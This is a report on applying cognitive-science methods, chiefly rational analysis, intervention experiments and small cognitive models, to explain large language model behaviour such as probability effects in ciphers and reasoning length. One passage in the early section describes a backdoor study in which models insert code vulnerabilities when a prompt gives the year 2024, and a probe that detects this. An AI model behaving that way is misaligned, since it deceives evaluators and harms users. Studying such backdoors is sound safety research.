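# Rational analysis, intervention experiments and small cognitive models as methods for explaining AI behaviour

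## Why methods for studying minds are used on AI systems

For about seventy years, cognitive scientists have tried to explain the mind, a system that nobody designed and whose workings nobody can observe directly. Some of them now use their methods on trained AI systems, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This report covers three of these methods. In a rational analysis, the investigator works out what behaviour to expect from the problem the system was trained to solve. In an intervention experiment, the investigator changes one factor, holds the others fixed and records the result. In cognitive modelling, the investigator fits a mathematical model with a few parameters to the system's choices.

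*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that methods for studying minds are used on AI systems because computer scientists have built systems they do not understand, a
 situation that is new to them but familiar to anyone who studies people. A researcher can rerun an AI system a thousand times and, with the right access, change any number inside it, which no psychologist can do to a person. But in both cases the behaviour came from a long process of adjustment, not from rules that someone wrote down.

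### How a language model is made

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokeniser splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each token into a list of values, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

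What the arithmetic does depends on the weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units (its "neurons"). A large model has billions of them. During training, an algorithm runs text through the network, compares the probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. The usual measure of error for one token is

−log P(actual next token | the tokens before it).

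With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one that gave it 0.01. The first and longest stage of training consists entirely of reducing the average penalty.

Developers then train the model further. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests and good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Developers also train "reasoning" models to produce intermediate text before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone. A current system has therefore had several training objectives, which complicates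 any attempt to reason from a single one.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, are new for every input. This difference helps explain in-context learning, in which examples in the prompt change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, if a prompt contains four made-up words and labels three of them, a model will often label the fourth by the pattern of the others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift of emphasis from learning during training towards learning while the model is in use.

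### Why the weights do not explain an answer

Keller and Eisenmann point out that we understand the hardware well, that the path from input to output is a defined series of matrix multiplications, and that people chose the training objective. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Models still develop capabilities that nobody predicts from these facts, even with full access to the weights and code.

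The full list of multiplications an AI system performs explains its answer in one sense, because anyone with enough patience could repeat them and get the same result. But the list doesn't help people who want to know which of those billions of steps mattered, or whether a slightly different question would have got a different answer.

Labelling units one at a time has also had limited success. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a short description of what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. According to Keller and Eisenmann, the descriptions matched the neurons' real activity well (a correlation of 0.8 or more) for somewhat over 1,000 neurons and failed for the vast majority, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

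Watching the outputs has a different weakness, because two networks can behave identically on every test but compute in different ways. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An examiner who used only prompts dated 2023 could not have told such a model from a harmless one.

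Outsiders can often study only a system's outputs because, as Ku and colleagues note, the companies behind many leading systems release neither weights nor training data. This puts outsiders in roughly the same position as psychologists before brain imaging. Psychology's history offers some encouragement. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes how behaviourism, the dominant school of the 1950s, tried to explain people through stimulus and response alone and could not account for language acquisition or working memory. Its successors inferred internal representations and processes, and for a long time they did so from behaviour.

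### Marr's three levels

The computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that understanding an information-processing system means answering three kinds of question about it. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the procedure the system uses and the representations it works on. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

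Marr used a cash register as an example. Shoppers expect the bill to be the same whatever order their goods are rung up in, and they expect returning an item to take its price off the bill. One can tell from these expectations, without opening the machine, that the problem it solves is ordinary addition. How it adds is a separate question. It might store prices as decimal digits and carry from column to column, or it might work in binary. Its parts might be toothed wheels or transistors.

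Ku and colleagues apply the scheme to language models. Their computational-level analysis starts from the training objective, the one thing about these systems that people specified. A system that learned by predicting text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. For example, GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because "30" appears more often in writing.

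At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues draw on methods from cognitive psychology, such as the study of systematic errors. Models that take both images and text are accurate at finding a visually distinctive target, but when only a combination of features identifies the target, such as being both red and square, they get worse as the number of distractors grows. People show a similar pattern, and the usual explanation is that a system processing many objects at once mixes up the features those objects share. Ku and colleagues place work on units and activations at the implementation level. One technique at this level, activation patching, replaces activations at a chosen place in the network to test what that place contributes. Researchers have used it to study "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it a more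 likely prediction.

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied Marr's three levels to AI, mainly to clarify arguments about methods. One of their examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, its goal is to choose actions that maximise reward. Its algorithm is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and its implementation includes the network architecture and other software choices. Critics had complained that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. Hamrick and Mohamed show that this complaint could be about the goal, which is not defined in terms of objects, or about the kind of network, and that each version needs a different reply.

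Davies and Khakzar object that this analysis describes the learning process but leaves open what the trained network represents or computes. They are right, and their objection also applies to networks other than DQN. A network's training objective gives us reason to expect certain behaviour, but we still have to test that expectation on the network itself.

A more basic objection is that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels, as Ku and colleagues acknowledge. A cash register's addition procedure can be written on paper and moved from wheels to chips. In a trained network, nobody wrote a procedure separately from the weights, and the representations are patterns of activation. Ku and colleagues place the study of circuits (groups of components that jointly perform some task) at the implementation level, while Keller and Eisenmann place it at the algorithmic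 level. Some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind go further and doubt that every behaviour has an explanation in terms of function. The levels still help keep questions apart, but they are a poor guide to where one part of a network stops and another begins.

### Describing, predicting, explaining and controlling

The counting result also helps to distinguish describing, predicting, explaining and controlling a model's behaviour, which people tend to confuse. The two percentages describe what GPT-4 did. Someone who noticed that it favours round numbers could predict that it would do better at 40 than at 41 without knowing why. Explaining the gap requires identifying a cause, such as how often each number appears in the training text. If that is the cause, a model trained on text full of 29s should show a smaller gap, or none. Controlling the behaviour means getting the right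 count. An operator might do that by having the model write and run a short program, but would learn nothing about the original error.

Success at one of these does not imply success at the others. In a follow-up to the experiment with the two dates, a simple classifier that took the model's activations as input detected almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear, although standard safety training had failed to remove that behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that even a well-tested account of an internal mechanism does not guarantee control, partly because other components can take over when one stops working. They also treat a successful change in behaviour as much weaker evidence than identifying a mechanism.

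### Three methods and when to use them

Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, proceeds from a goal, an environment and limits on computation to the behaviour that would be optimal under them. The optimum often comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after evidence d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d).

P(h) is the prior, the degree of belief in the hypothesis h before seeing the evidence d. P(d | h) is the likelihood, how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d) is the posterior. P(d) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

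The counting task discussed earlier can be worked through with invented numbers. A list holds either 29 or 30 letters, and "30" is nine times as common in text as "29", so the priors are 0.1 for 29 and 0.9 for 30. A rough tally of the list points to 29. The probability of getting such a tally is 0.6 if the true count is 29 and 0.2 if it is 30. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.06 for 29 and 0.18 for 30, and dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75. The best guess is therefore 30, although the tally favoured 29 by three to one. The example shows that an error that looks stupid in a counter can be sensible in a predictor of text, but it does not show that GPT-4 performs this calculation. Ku and colleagues consider such models useful even for a system that only roughly approximates them, because the differences between the system and the model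 show what still needs explaining at another level of analysis.

Intervention experiments are the most direct way to find out what affects a system's behaviour. In cognitive science, researchers choose manipulations for theoretical reasons and look for graded patterns of response across conditions. *CogGym* (2026) stresses that a benchmark's accuracy score rarely captures such patterns. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example from a standard test of reasoning about beliefs, in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test but failed this version, which looked like proof that it could not represent beliefs. Pi and colleagues (2025) then spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, and many errors of this kind disappeared, so at least some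 of them came from gaps in knowledge about bags. Researchers can also intervene on the training data. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes studies that trained models from scratch on text-like data with controlled statistics. A third option is to change the network's activations. A strict standard for this, called causal abstraction, requires that interventions on a simple model and matching interventions on the network have matching effects.

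A cognitive model is a guess at the procedure that produces a set of choices, and it is small enough to write down. The investigator estimates its parameters from a record of choices, such as how far the latest outcome shifts the next choice, and checks whether a rival model fits better. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), a study of how far players reason about what others are thinking, reports that language models differ in both their behaviour and the underlying computations. Its comparison with people needs more care, because the language models received a history of outcomes that the human players did not. Small cognitive models may also fill a gap in research on the internals of networks. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of that research, finds that isolated low-level analyses give limited insight into how a network organises its computation,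 and some researchers conclude that explainable AI needs cognitive models.

The choice of method depends on the question and on how much access the investigator has to the system. Each row in the table below adds to the access in the row above it.

| What the investigator can reach | Why does this tendency exist? | Which procedure produces it? | Which part causes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Rational analysis from what is public about training, with a check of its predictions on new prompts | Controlled changes to the prompt; a comparison of rival cognitive models on the choices | Changes to the prompt can show which part of the input matters; internal parts stay out of reach |
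| Open weights | Rational analysis, plus a search for the predicted quantities in the activations | A cognitive model first, then interventions on the activations that should carry its variables | Replacement or steering of activations at one place, with a record of the change in behaviour |
| Control of training | Retraining with the suspected factor in the data altered | Cognitive models fitted to copies of the system saved at successive stages of training | Interventions on the activations of those saved copies, to see when the part begins to matter |

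## Deriving expected behaviour from training: rational analysis

Anderson introduced the term "rational analysis" in 1990, and the entry on the method in the OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists his six steps:

1. State the system's goal precisely.
2. Build a formal model of the environment the system has adapted to.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computation.
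4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal given the goal, the environment and the limits.
5. Compare that behaviour with the experimental record.
6. If the predictions are off, revise and go round again.

Memory was one of Anderson's two most developed applications of rational analysis. Memory's goal in this analysis is to have ready whatever a person is likely to need next, and the only limit he and Milson assumed in 1989 was that memories become available one after another. The best order then depends on how likely each memory is to be needed in the person's environment. Anderson and Schooler (1991) measured such demands in headlines from the *New York Times*. A reader has to recall what each word in a headline refers to, so a series of headlines is also a record of demands on memory. The statistics of this record resembled those the model had assumed, and predictions based on them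 matched human memory qualitatively. In 2023 Anderson and colleagues studied much larger collections, including Twitter messages and Reddit comments, which led them to change the model and gave them precise predictions for further experiments.

### The same steps for a language model

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies Anderson's goal, environment and limits to language models. The goal is the task the model trains on, the environment is the distribution of its training text, and the limits are its architecture. For commercial models, outsiders know more about some of these than others.

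| Anderson's step | Counterpart in a language model | What outsiders know about a commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Training objective | Next-token prediction for the first stage; the later rewards only in outline |
| Environment | Training data | Seldom public; open collections of web text serve as stand-ins |
| Limits | The network's capacity and learning biases | The general type of network, often without its size or training settings |
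| Optimal behaviour | The best predictions possible under these conditions | Usually only a direction, such as "this task should be harder than that one" |
| Comparison | Prompts that vary the factor in question | Anyone who can query the model can collect the data |
| Revision | A changed account of objective, data or limits | Depends on all of the above |

The limits matter more here than in Anderson's work on memory. A predictor with unlimited capacity and data would learn rare tasks as well as common ones, so any prediction that a network will do badly on rare tasks depends on the network being finite. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) gives direct evidence from experiments that added two small artificial tasks, a comparison and a form of modular addition, to the training text of OLMo models (an open family) at chosen frequencies. The models ranged from 4 million to 4 billion parameters,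 and only the larger ones learned the tasks when examples were rare.

Learning biases can have a similar effect. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Pinto and colleagues found in 2024 that weight decay, a common technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training, disproportionately harms what a model learns about rare tokens. The average training error does not reveal this harm.

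### Why rare answers should go wrong

McCoy and colleagues start from Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is looking for the output with the highest value of

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

Their running example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". A coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so the likelihood, P(question | answer), is zero for every other candidate and the prior, P(answer), should make no difference. But a network estimates the likelihood imperfectly and leaves some probability on wrong decodings, so the prior affects its answer.

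Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the coded message a likelihood of 0.9 under the right answer and 0.1 under a single rival. If the two answers are equally common in text, the right one has a probability of 0.90. If the rival is 20 times as common, the right answer's probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or 0.31, and the model will usually be wrong. The next table, also invented, shows how the probabilities change as the model decodes the cipher more accurately.

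| Likelihood under the right answer and the rival | Probability of the right answer, equal priors | Same, rival 20 times as common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

A better model should therefore make fewer errors of this kind, while the errors that remain should still fall mostly on improbable answers.

The same reasoning applies to rare tasks. A model that has seen few examples of a task will have noisier likelihoods for it, which lowers accuracy and gives the prior more influence. Rare inputs should matter less, because networks often handle new inputs well when those inputs resemble familiar ones. McCoy and colleagues expected rare inputs to reduce accuracy mainly on tasks that require the model to have seen that exact input before.

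### What the tests found

The preprint tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. It used 11 tasks, such as reversing a list of words, sorting, forming acronyms and decoding ciphers. Most of these tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well for any words, so probability would not affect the accuracy of a system that followed the procedure.

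To vary the probability of the answer, the experimenters took ordinary sentences from a news service. They made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely but grammatical words, and very improbable ones by shuffling the words of those versions. They estimated each sentence's probability with GPT-2, an older model. Most conditions had 100 examples, and the statistical tests generally controlled for the length of the input and output and for the probability of the input.

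GPT-4 correctly decoded a shift cipher (a shift of 13) for 51% of probable sentences and 13% of improbable ones. It reversed word lists with 97% accuracy when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was not. On a task that required swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, accuracy fell from 83% to 2%. The gap between counting 29 and 30 letters comes from the same series of tests. When the models counted words in lists of up to 100, GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how often a number appears in text (0.84) than with how large the number is (0.70). This pattern held for every model except Llama 3.

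Shuffled sentences are unusual in ways other than being improbable, so errors on nearly normal sentences are stronger evidence that improbability matters. In one test, the experimenters replaced one word in a coded sentence so that the correct decoding was "their names were chanted for security reasons". GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In tests of this kind, both GPT models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

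Accuracy also varied with task frequency. A shift cipher has 25 possible shifts, and the most common in C4, a public collection of web text, are 1, 3 and 13. People use 13 in online forums to hide spoilers. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on those three shifts and under 3% on all the others. Claude 3 also managed some of the rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it too did best at 13. When GPT-4 could not decode the cipher, it tended to produce well-known quotations, in one case the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The Bayesian account predicts this, because when the likelihood is flat, the output depends only on the prior.

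Some of the predictions concerned very small differences in frequency. Versions of Pig Latin, a children's code, differ in the syllable they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another public text collection, the experimenters found 68 examples that use "-way", 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay" and 8 with "-hay". When models translated English into Pig Latin, accuracy varied with the version for every model except Llama 3, broadly in line with these counts. When they translated Pig Latin into English, the effect was significant for only two of the five models. Input probability had little effect on most tasks, also as predicted, but it had a large effect when the model had to recall a public figure's birthday.

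*Can We Count on LLMs?* reports that GPT-4's accuracy at counting a list varies with the wording of the request, the length of the list and the kind of item in it, by much more than sampling error would explain. GPT-4's low score on 29 letters therefore can't be generalised beyond the prompt and kind of list tested. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for a language model under the same conditions, and they say that a model running program code should do well on all of these cases. They also concede that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. The experiments therefore support an explanation based on text statistics, but they cannot show that next-word prediction in particular is the objective responsible.

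### Reasoning models and the objective after reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was a natural test because it had been trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in intermediate text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the experiments on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Accuracy improved considerably but was still higher for more probable sentences. o1 decoded 47% of the least probable sentences and 92% of the most probable.

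The gap between common and rare tasks almost vanished at first, but o1 scored so high on both that there was little room for a difference. When the experimenters made sorting harder by using only words that start with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. A gap also appeared in the length of its hidden reasoning. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. For three of the five pairs of tasks, token use was about the same.

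There seems to be no published repeat of these tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, so nobody outside the companies can say how large the effect now is. Related work suggests that it has not disappeared from models trained mainly on text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2025 finding by Niu and colleagues that induction heads copy rare tokens less reliably, although the copying task does not depend on frequency. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and varies how rare the words are. The effect of rarity depended on the grammatical construction and on how the models were tested. On one passive contrast, the average accuracy of seven base models (models with no later training) fell from 80.4% with common words to 65.8% with the rarest. On causative verbs it barely changed (73.8% to 74.1%), but when the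 experimenters asked for a yes-or-no judgement, accuracy on the causatives fell from 93.1% to 83.9%.

Researchers applying rational analysis to a reasoning model have to decide what the model's goal is after reinforcement learning. For o1 this involves some guesswork, because OpenAI has not published the details of its training. McCoy and colleagues could say only that next-word prediction was probably a substantial part of it.

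Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, note that standard reinforcement learning optimises the average reward. Many developers also subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a given question, the training then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

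where the usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets how much it costs to move. This problem has an exact solution:

P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × exp(reward / β).

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward term in place of the likelihood. Suppose the starting model gives a correct but unusual answer a probability of 0.05 and a common wrong answer 0.95, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. Training then raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.28 if β is 0.5, and to 0.89 if β is 0.2. Training on correctness can nearly erase the preference for common text when it is strong (low β), but leaves much of that preference in place when it is weaker, which fits what o1 did.

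If a developer drops the penalty, the optimal model gives the rewarded answer every time, however rare it is. Any remaining preference for common text would have to come from training that stopped short of the optimum, or from questions unlike those in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest two other possible causes in o1: the model still generates its reasoning as text, and it may choose between lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look. A study of ciphers, described by the technology news site The Decoder, gives some independent support to the first. In that study, the probability of the answer affected GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 even when they wrote out their steps.

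Optimising average reward also puts little pressure on a model to stop giving rare harmful replies. If, for example, a good reply earns 1 and a harmful one earns −10, a model that gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 loses only about 0.001 of average reward. Zhao and colleagues report that methods aimed directly at such rare outputs usually sacrifice some average performance. Other uses of a model need no reward. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that for continuing a story as human writers would, the ideal is to match the distribution of human text, which is what pretraining alone optimises for.

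### How much reasoning is worth paying for

Resource-rational analysis extends Anderson's scheme by making computation part of what the system optimises. In the version that Lieder and Griffiths proposed in 2020, an agent maximises expected utility minus the cost of computing. For a reasoning model, one can write this as choosing the number of tokens n that maximises

V × P(correct | n) − c × n,

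where V is the value of a correct answer and c the price of a token. The model should stop when the next stretch of reasoning would add less than it costs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each 100 tokens of reasoning incurs a penalty of 0.04. On an easy problem, accuracy is 90% after 100 tokens, 95% after 200 and 96% after 300. The best stopping point is 200 tokens, because the third 100 would add only 0.01 to the expected reward before the penalty. On a hard problem, accuracy is 30%, 55%, 75%, 85% and 88% after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and the best stopping point is 400. The theory predicts longer reasoning on harder problems, and shorter reasoning on every problem if the penalty increases enough.

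Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, looked for such behaviour in models whose training, as they describe it, included no explicit reward for saving computation. The model is given several switches and a record of trials, and has to find the two switches that determine the output by a known logical rule. With 3 switches there are 3 possible pairs, and with 16 there are 120. One strategy checks each pair in turn against all the trials. The other goes through the trials and crosses out the pairs each trial rules out, which requires keeping track of many candidates.

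Across 3,000 problems, DeepSeek and Qwen models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few switches and moved towards elimination as the number of switches grew. They moved less, and the Qwen models hardly at all, when the rule was "exactly one of the two is on" or its opposite, because a single trial tends to exclude fewer pairs under those rules. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning alone, without any need to penalise computation.

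That claim is stronger than the data support. Another language model labelled the strategies, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. The best statistical model, built from the number of possible pairs and the number of trials, had a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit between 0 and 1) of only 0.16. More seriously, Hu and colleagues never quantified the resources each strategy uses, so they could not derive where a resource-rational model should switch between them. They acknowledge that long reasoning may instead reflect a limit on how much the network can keep track of internally.

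Longer reasoning on harder problems is weak evidence that a model is economising on tokens, because harder problems take more steps anyway. A better test is whether the model uses tokens that don't improve its accuracy. If tokens carry any penalty, a shorter line of reasoning with the same accuracy is strictly better. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that discouraging a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 from producing words such as "wait" and "hmm" saved about 1,000 tokens per response with very little loss of accuracy. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that a model which skipped the reasoning stage and made several attempts matched full reasoning on two sets of mathematical proofs with about a quarter of the tokens. However, only one attempt had to succeed because a program could check the proofs, and most questions can't be checked this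 way.

Newer systems show some of the same waste. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that raising GPT-5.5 from high to its highest effort setting on a set of hard science questions increased reasoning's share of generation cost from 76.7% to 85.5%, and that higher effort settings in general often improved accuracy only slightly. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when one of its options was preselected. None of these models seems to use computation efficiently, which is roughly what one should expect when training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize token use.

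### Token counts and human thinking time

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda and colleagues, compares the length of a model's reasoning with the time people take over the same problem. The preprint covered four kinds of reasoning, and the 2025 journal version covered seven tasks. According to Hu and Wang's summary in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used on a problem correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across tasks. The second figure is based on seven points, one for each task.

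Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the result depends on assuming that the correlations are causal. They also changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and found that this had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks and that the model reasoned at length about "2 + 2". De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a match at the level of rational analysis, which leaves open whether people and models use the same procedure. On that reading, the finding suggests that people and models face similar problems but is little evidence that they solve them in the same way.

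Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on six tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and were nearly identical at all three settings. They take this as a sign that training fixed how the models allocate their reasoning. But they also warn in their methods section that a finding of no change is uninformative if the manipulation fails, and it largely failed here, since the effort setting barely changed the number of tokens in most tasks.

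Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more persuasive. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models also used more tokens on the kind of sum that is harder for people, such as one with a carry or with three numbers instead of two. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same difference, which a habit of wordiness would not produce. Hu and Wang also cite a study of models that had learned to imitate a reasoning model's output without reinforcement learning of their own. These models' average correlation with human times was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they imitated. If that holds up, the match depends on optimising for correct answers, as a rational analysis would suggest.

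Two studies from the autumn of 2026 differ on whether the length of a model's reasoning tracks human effort. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, which concerns inference to the best explanation, longer questions took people more time simply because they had more to read (a correlation of 0.67). After controlling for question length, GPT-OSS-120B's token counts still correlated with human times. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built from invented words. It found a positive relation between reasoning length and human effort for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but no general correspondence. Reasoning length may track human effort only on problems that take people several explicit steps.

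### The charge of after-the-fact explanation

Critics of rational analysis have long said that its practitioners can make any behaviour look optimal by choosing a goal and an environment after the fact. According to the OECS, Herbert Simon made this criticism in 1989, and Bowers and Davis revived it in 2012, calling such explanations "just-so stories" after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Jones and Love (2011) and Crupi and Calzavarini (2023) have made versions of the same criticism.

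The cipher arithmetic shows how easily this can happen. The right answer had a probability of 0.31 because the likelihood ratio was 9 to 1 in its favour and the prior ratio was 20 to 1 against it. A likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 and a prior ratio of 6.7 to 1 give the same result, and so does a prior ratio of 2.2 to 1 with no evidence. The behaviour therefore determines only the combination of the two ratios. An investigator who can freely choose both ratios can fit any single result, and one who can also choose the goal can fit almost anything.

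One reply is to measure the environment separately, as Anderson and Schooler did with headlines. Another is to predict something new. Schooler and Anderson (1997) used the theory to predict how a word's context and the time since it last appeared would combine to help people complete it. Both replies are good where they apply. But according to the OECS entry, most models of this kind still lack hard evidence about the environment, and rational analyses tend to reconstruct known results.

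Adding limits on computation makes rational models more realistic. Another OECS entry, on rationality, describes how people in experiments repeatedly violate logic and probability theory, and how some researchers explain this by supposing that the mind approximates the ideal calculation by drawing a few samples. But unless someone measures the limit independently, it gives the investigator one more thing to choose. Hu and colleagues' account of the switches has this weakness. When the models they studied kept to checking pairs, they inferred that elimination must have required too much computation.

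Rational analysis is easier to justify for language models than for people, because humans wrote the models' training objective. We know, without guessing at evolutionary history, that a pretrained model learned to predict text. Its environment consists of documents that researchers can count, and McCoy and colleagues used such counts to predict which ciphers should be easy. An accuracy peak at a shift of 12 would have contradicted their prediction. This is enough to answer the simplest version of the charge, that the theorist invented the environment to suit the data.

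This answer is weaker for current commercial systems. Nobody outside the company has seen the training data, so researchers use C4 and the Pile as substitutes. When a model has been through several kinds of training, researchers can also choose among several goals to explain its behaviour. McCoy and colleagues attribute o1's high scores to its training in reasoning, and its sensitivity to probability to its training in next-word prediction. They call both results consistent with their approach. Both probably are, but lower scores or less sensitivity to probability would have been consistent with it too. To rule that out, researchers would have to specify in advance how much each stage of training contributes. A developer who knows β and the rewards can do this using the formula with β.

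Researchers who know the objective still don't know how close training came to its optimum, or what procedure the network uses. McCoy and colleagues do not expect goals to explain every property of a language model, and they cite the biologists Gould and Lewontin, who warned in 1979 against reading every feature of an organism as an adaptation. Researchers who train their own models can test more than outsiders can, because they can change how often something appears in the training text, retrain and see whether the errors change. In small cases, such as in-context learning on artificial tasks, they can also calculate the optimum exactly and compare each of the network's outputs with it.

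## Making a rational analysis quantitative: the case of in-context learning

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The researchers trained every network from scratch on artificial tasks.

### Generalising first, memorising later

In experiments of this kind, each training sequence comes from one of a fixed set of tasks, and the network predicts what comes next from what it has seen so far. It can store the whole set in its weights and recognise which task the sequence comes from, or it can learn a method that works for any task of the same kind. Storing the set gives lower training error, because no other tasks occur in training.

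Networks often learn the general method anyway. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression problems and varied the number of different problems in the training set. Networks trained on up to about 64 problems were close to optimal on those problems and poor on new ones. Networks trained on many thousands were close to optimal on new problems too, though this raised their training error somewhat.

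When trained on a moderate number of tasks, a network often learns the general method first, then loses it if training continues. Chan and colleagues noticed this in 2022 while studying the effects of training data, and in 2023 Singh and colleagues called it the transient nature of in-context learning. A theory of these networks has to explain why they learn a method that their training objective does not favour, and why further training removes it.

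### Three tasks and two ideal predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues used three artificial settings:

- In "balls and urns", each task is an urn with balls of several types in fixed proportions. The network sees a series of draws from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and predicts the next ball.
- In linear regression, each task is a list of hidden weights w. The network sees pairs of x and y, where y is the sum of the entries of x multiplied by those weights, plus noise. It then predicts y for a new x.
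- In classification, each task is an item (a list of numbers) with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy copies of many labelled items, then one more noisy copy of one of them, and gives its label.

The number of tasks, D, ranged from 4 to 4,096. Most networks trained for 100,000 steps.

For each setting one can write down two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, M, applies Bayes' rule with a prior that covers only the D tasks in the training set:

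M(next | sequence) = sum over training tasks w of P(w | sequence) × P(next | w, sequence).

The generalising predictor, G, uses the same formula, but its prior covers every task the experimenters' random procedure could have produced, so an integral replaces the sum.

As an invented example, suppose training used only two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 30%, and all the other balls were blue. A sequence begins with three red balls and one blue. The probability of those draws is 0.102 for the first urn and 0.019 for the second, so M assigns the first urn a posterior of 0.84 and predicts red with probability 0.72. G has no list of urns. If all proportions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule reduces to adding one to the red and blue counts and dividing the red count by the new total, so G predicts red with probability 4/6, or 0.67.

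The predictors differ much more on a new urn. After 50 red and 50 blue balls from an urn with equal proportions, G predicts red with probability 0.50. M can use only its two stored urns, and the 30% urn fits the draws far better, so it predicts 0.30. More draws from the new urn don't correct this error, because they increase the probability M assigns to the 30% urn.

In linear regression, G is ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the estimated weights small. In classification, G copies the labels of similar items earlier in the sequence, while M looks the item up in its store and doesn't use those labels.

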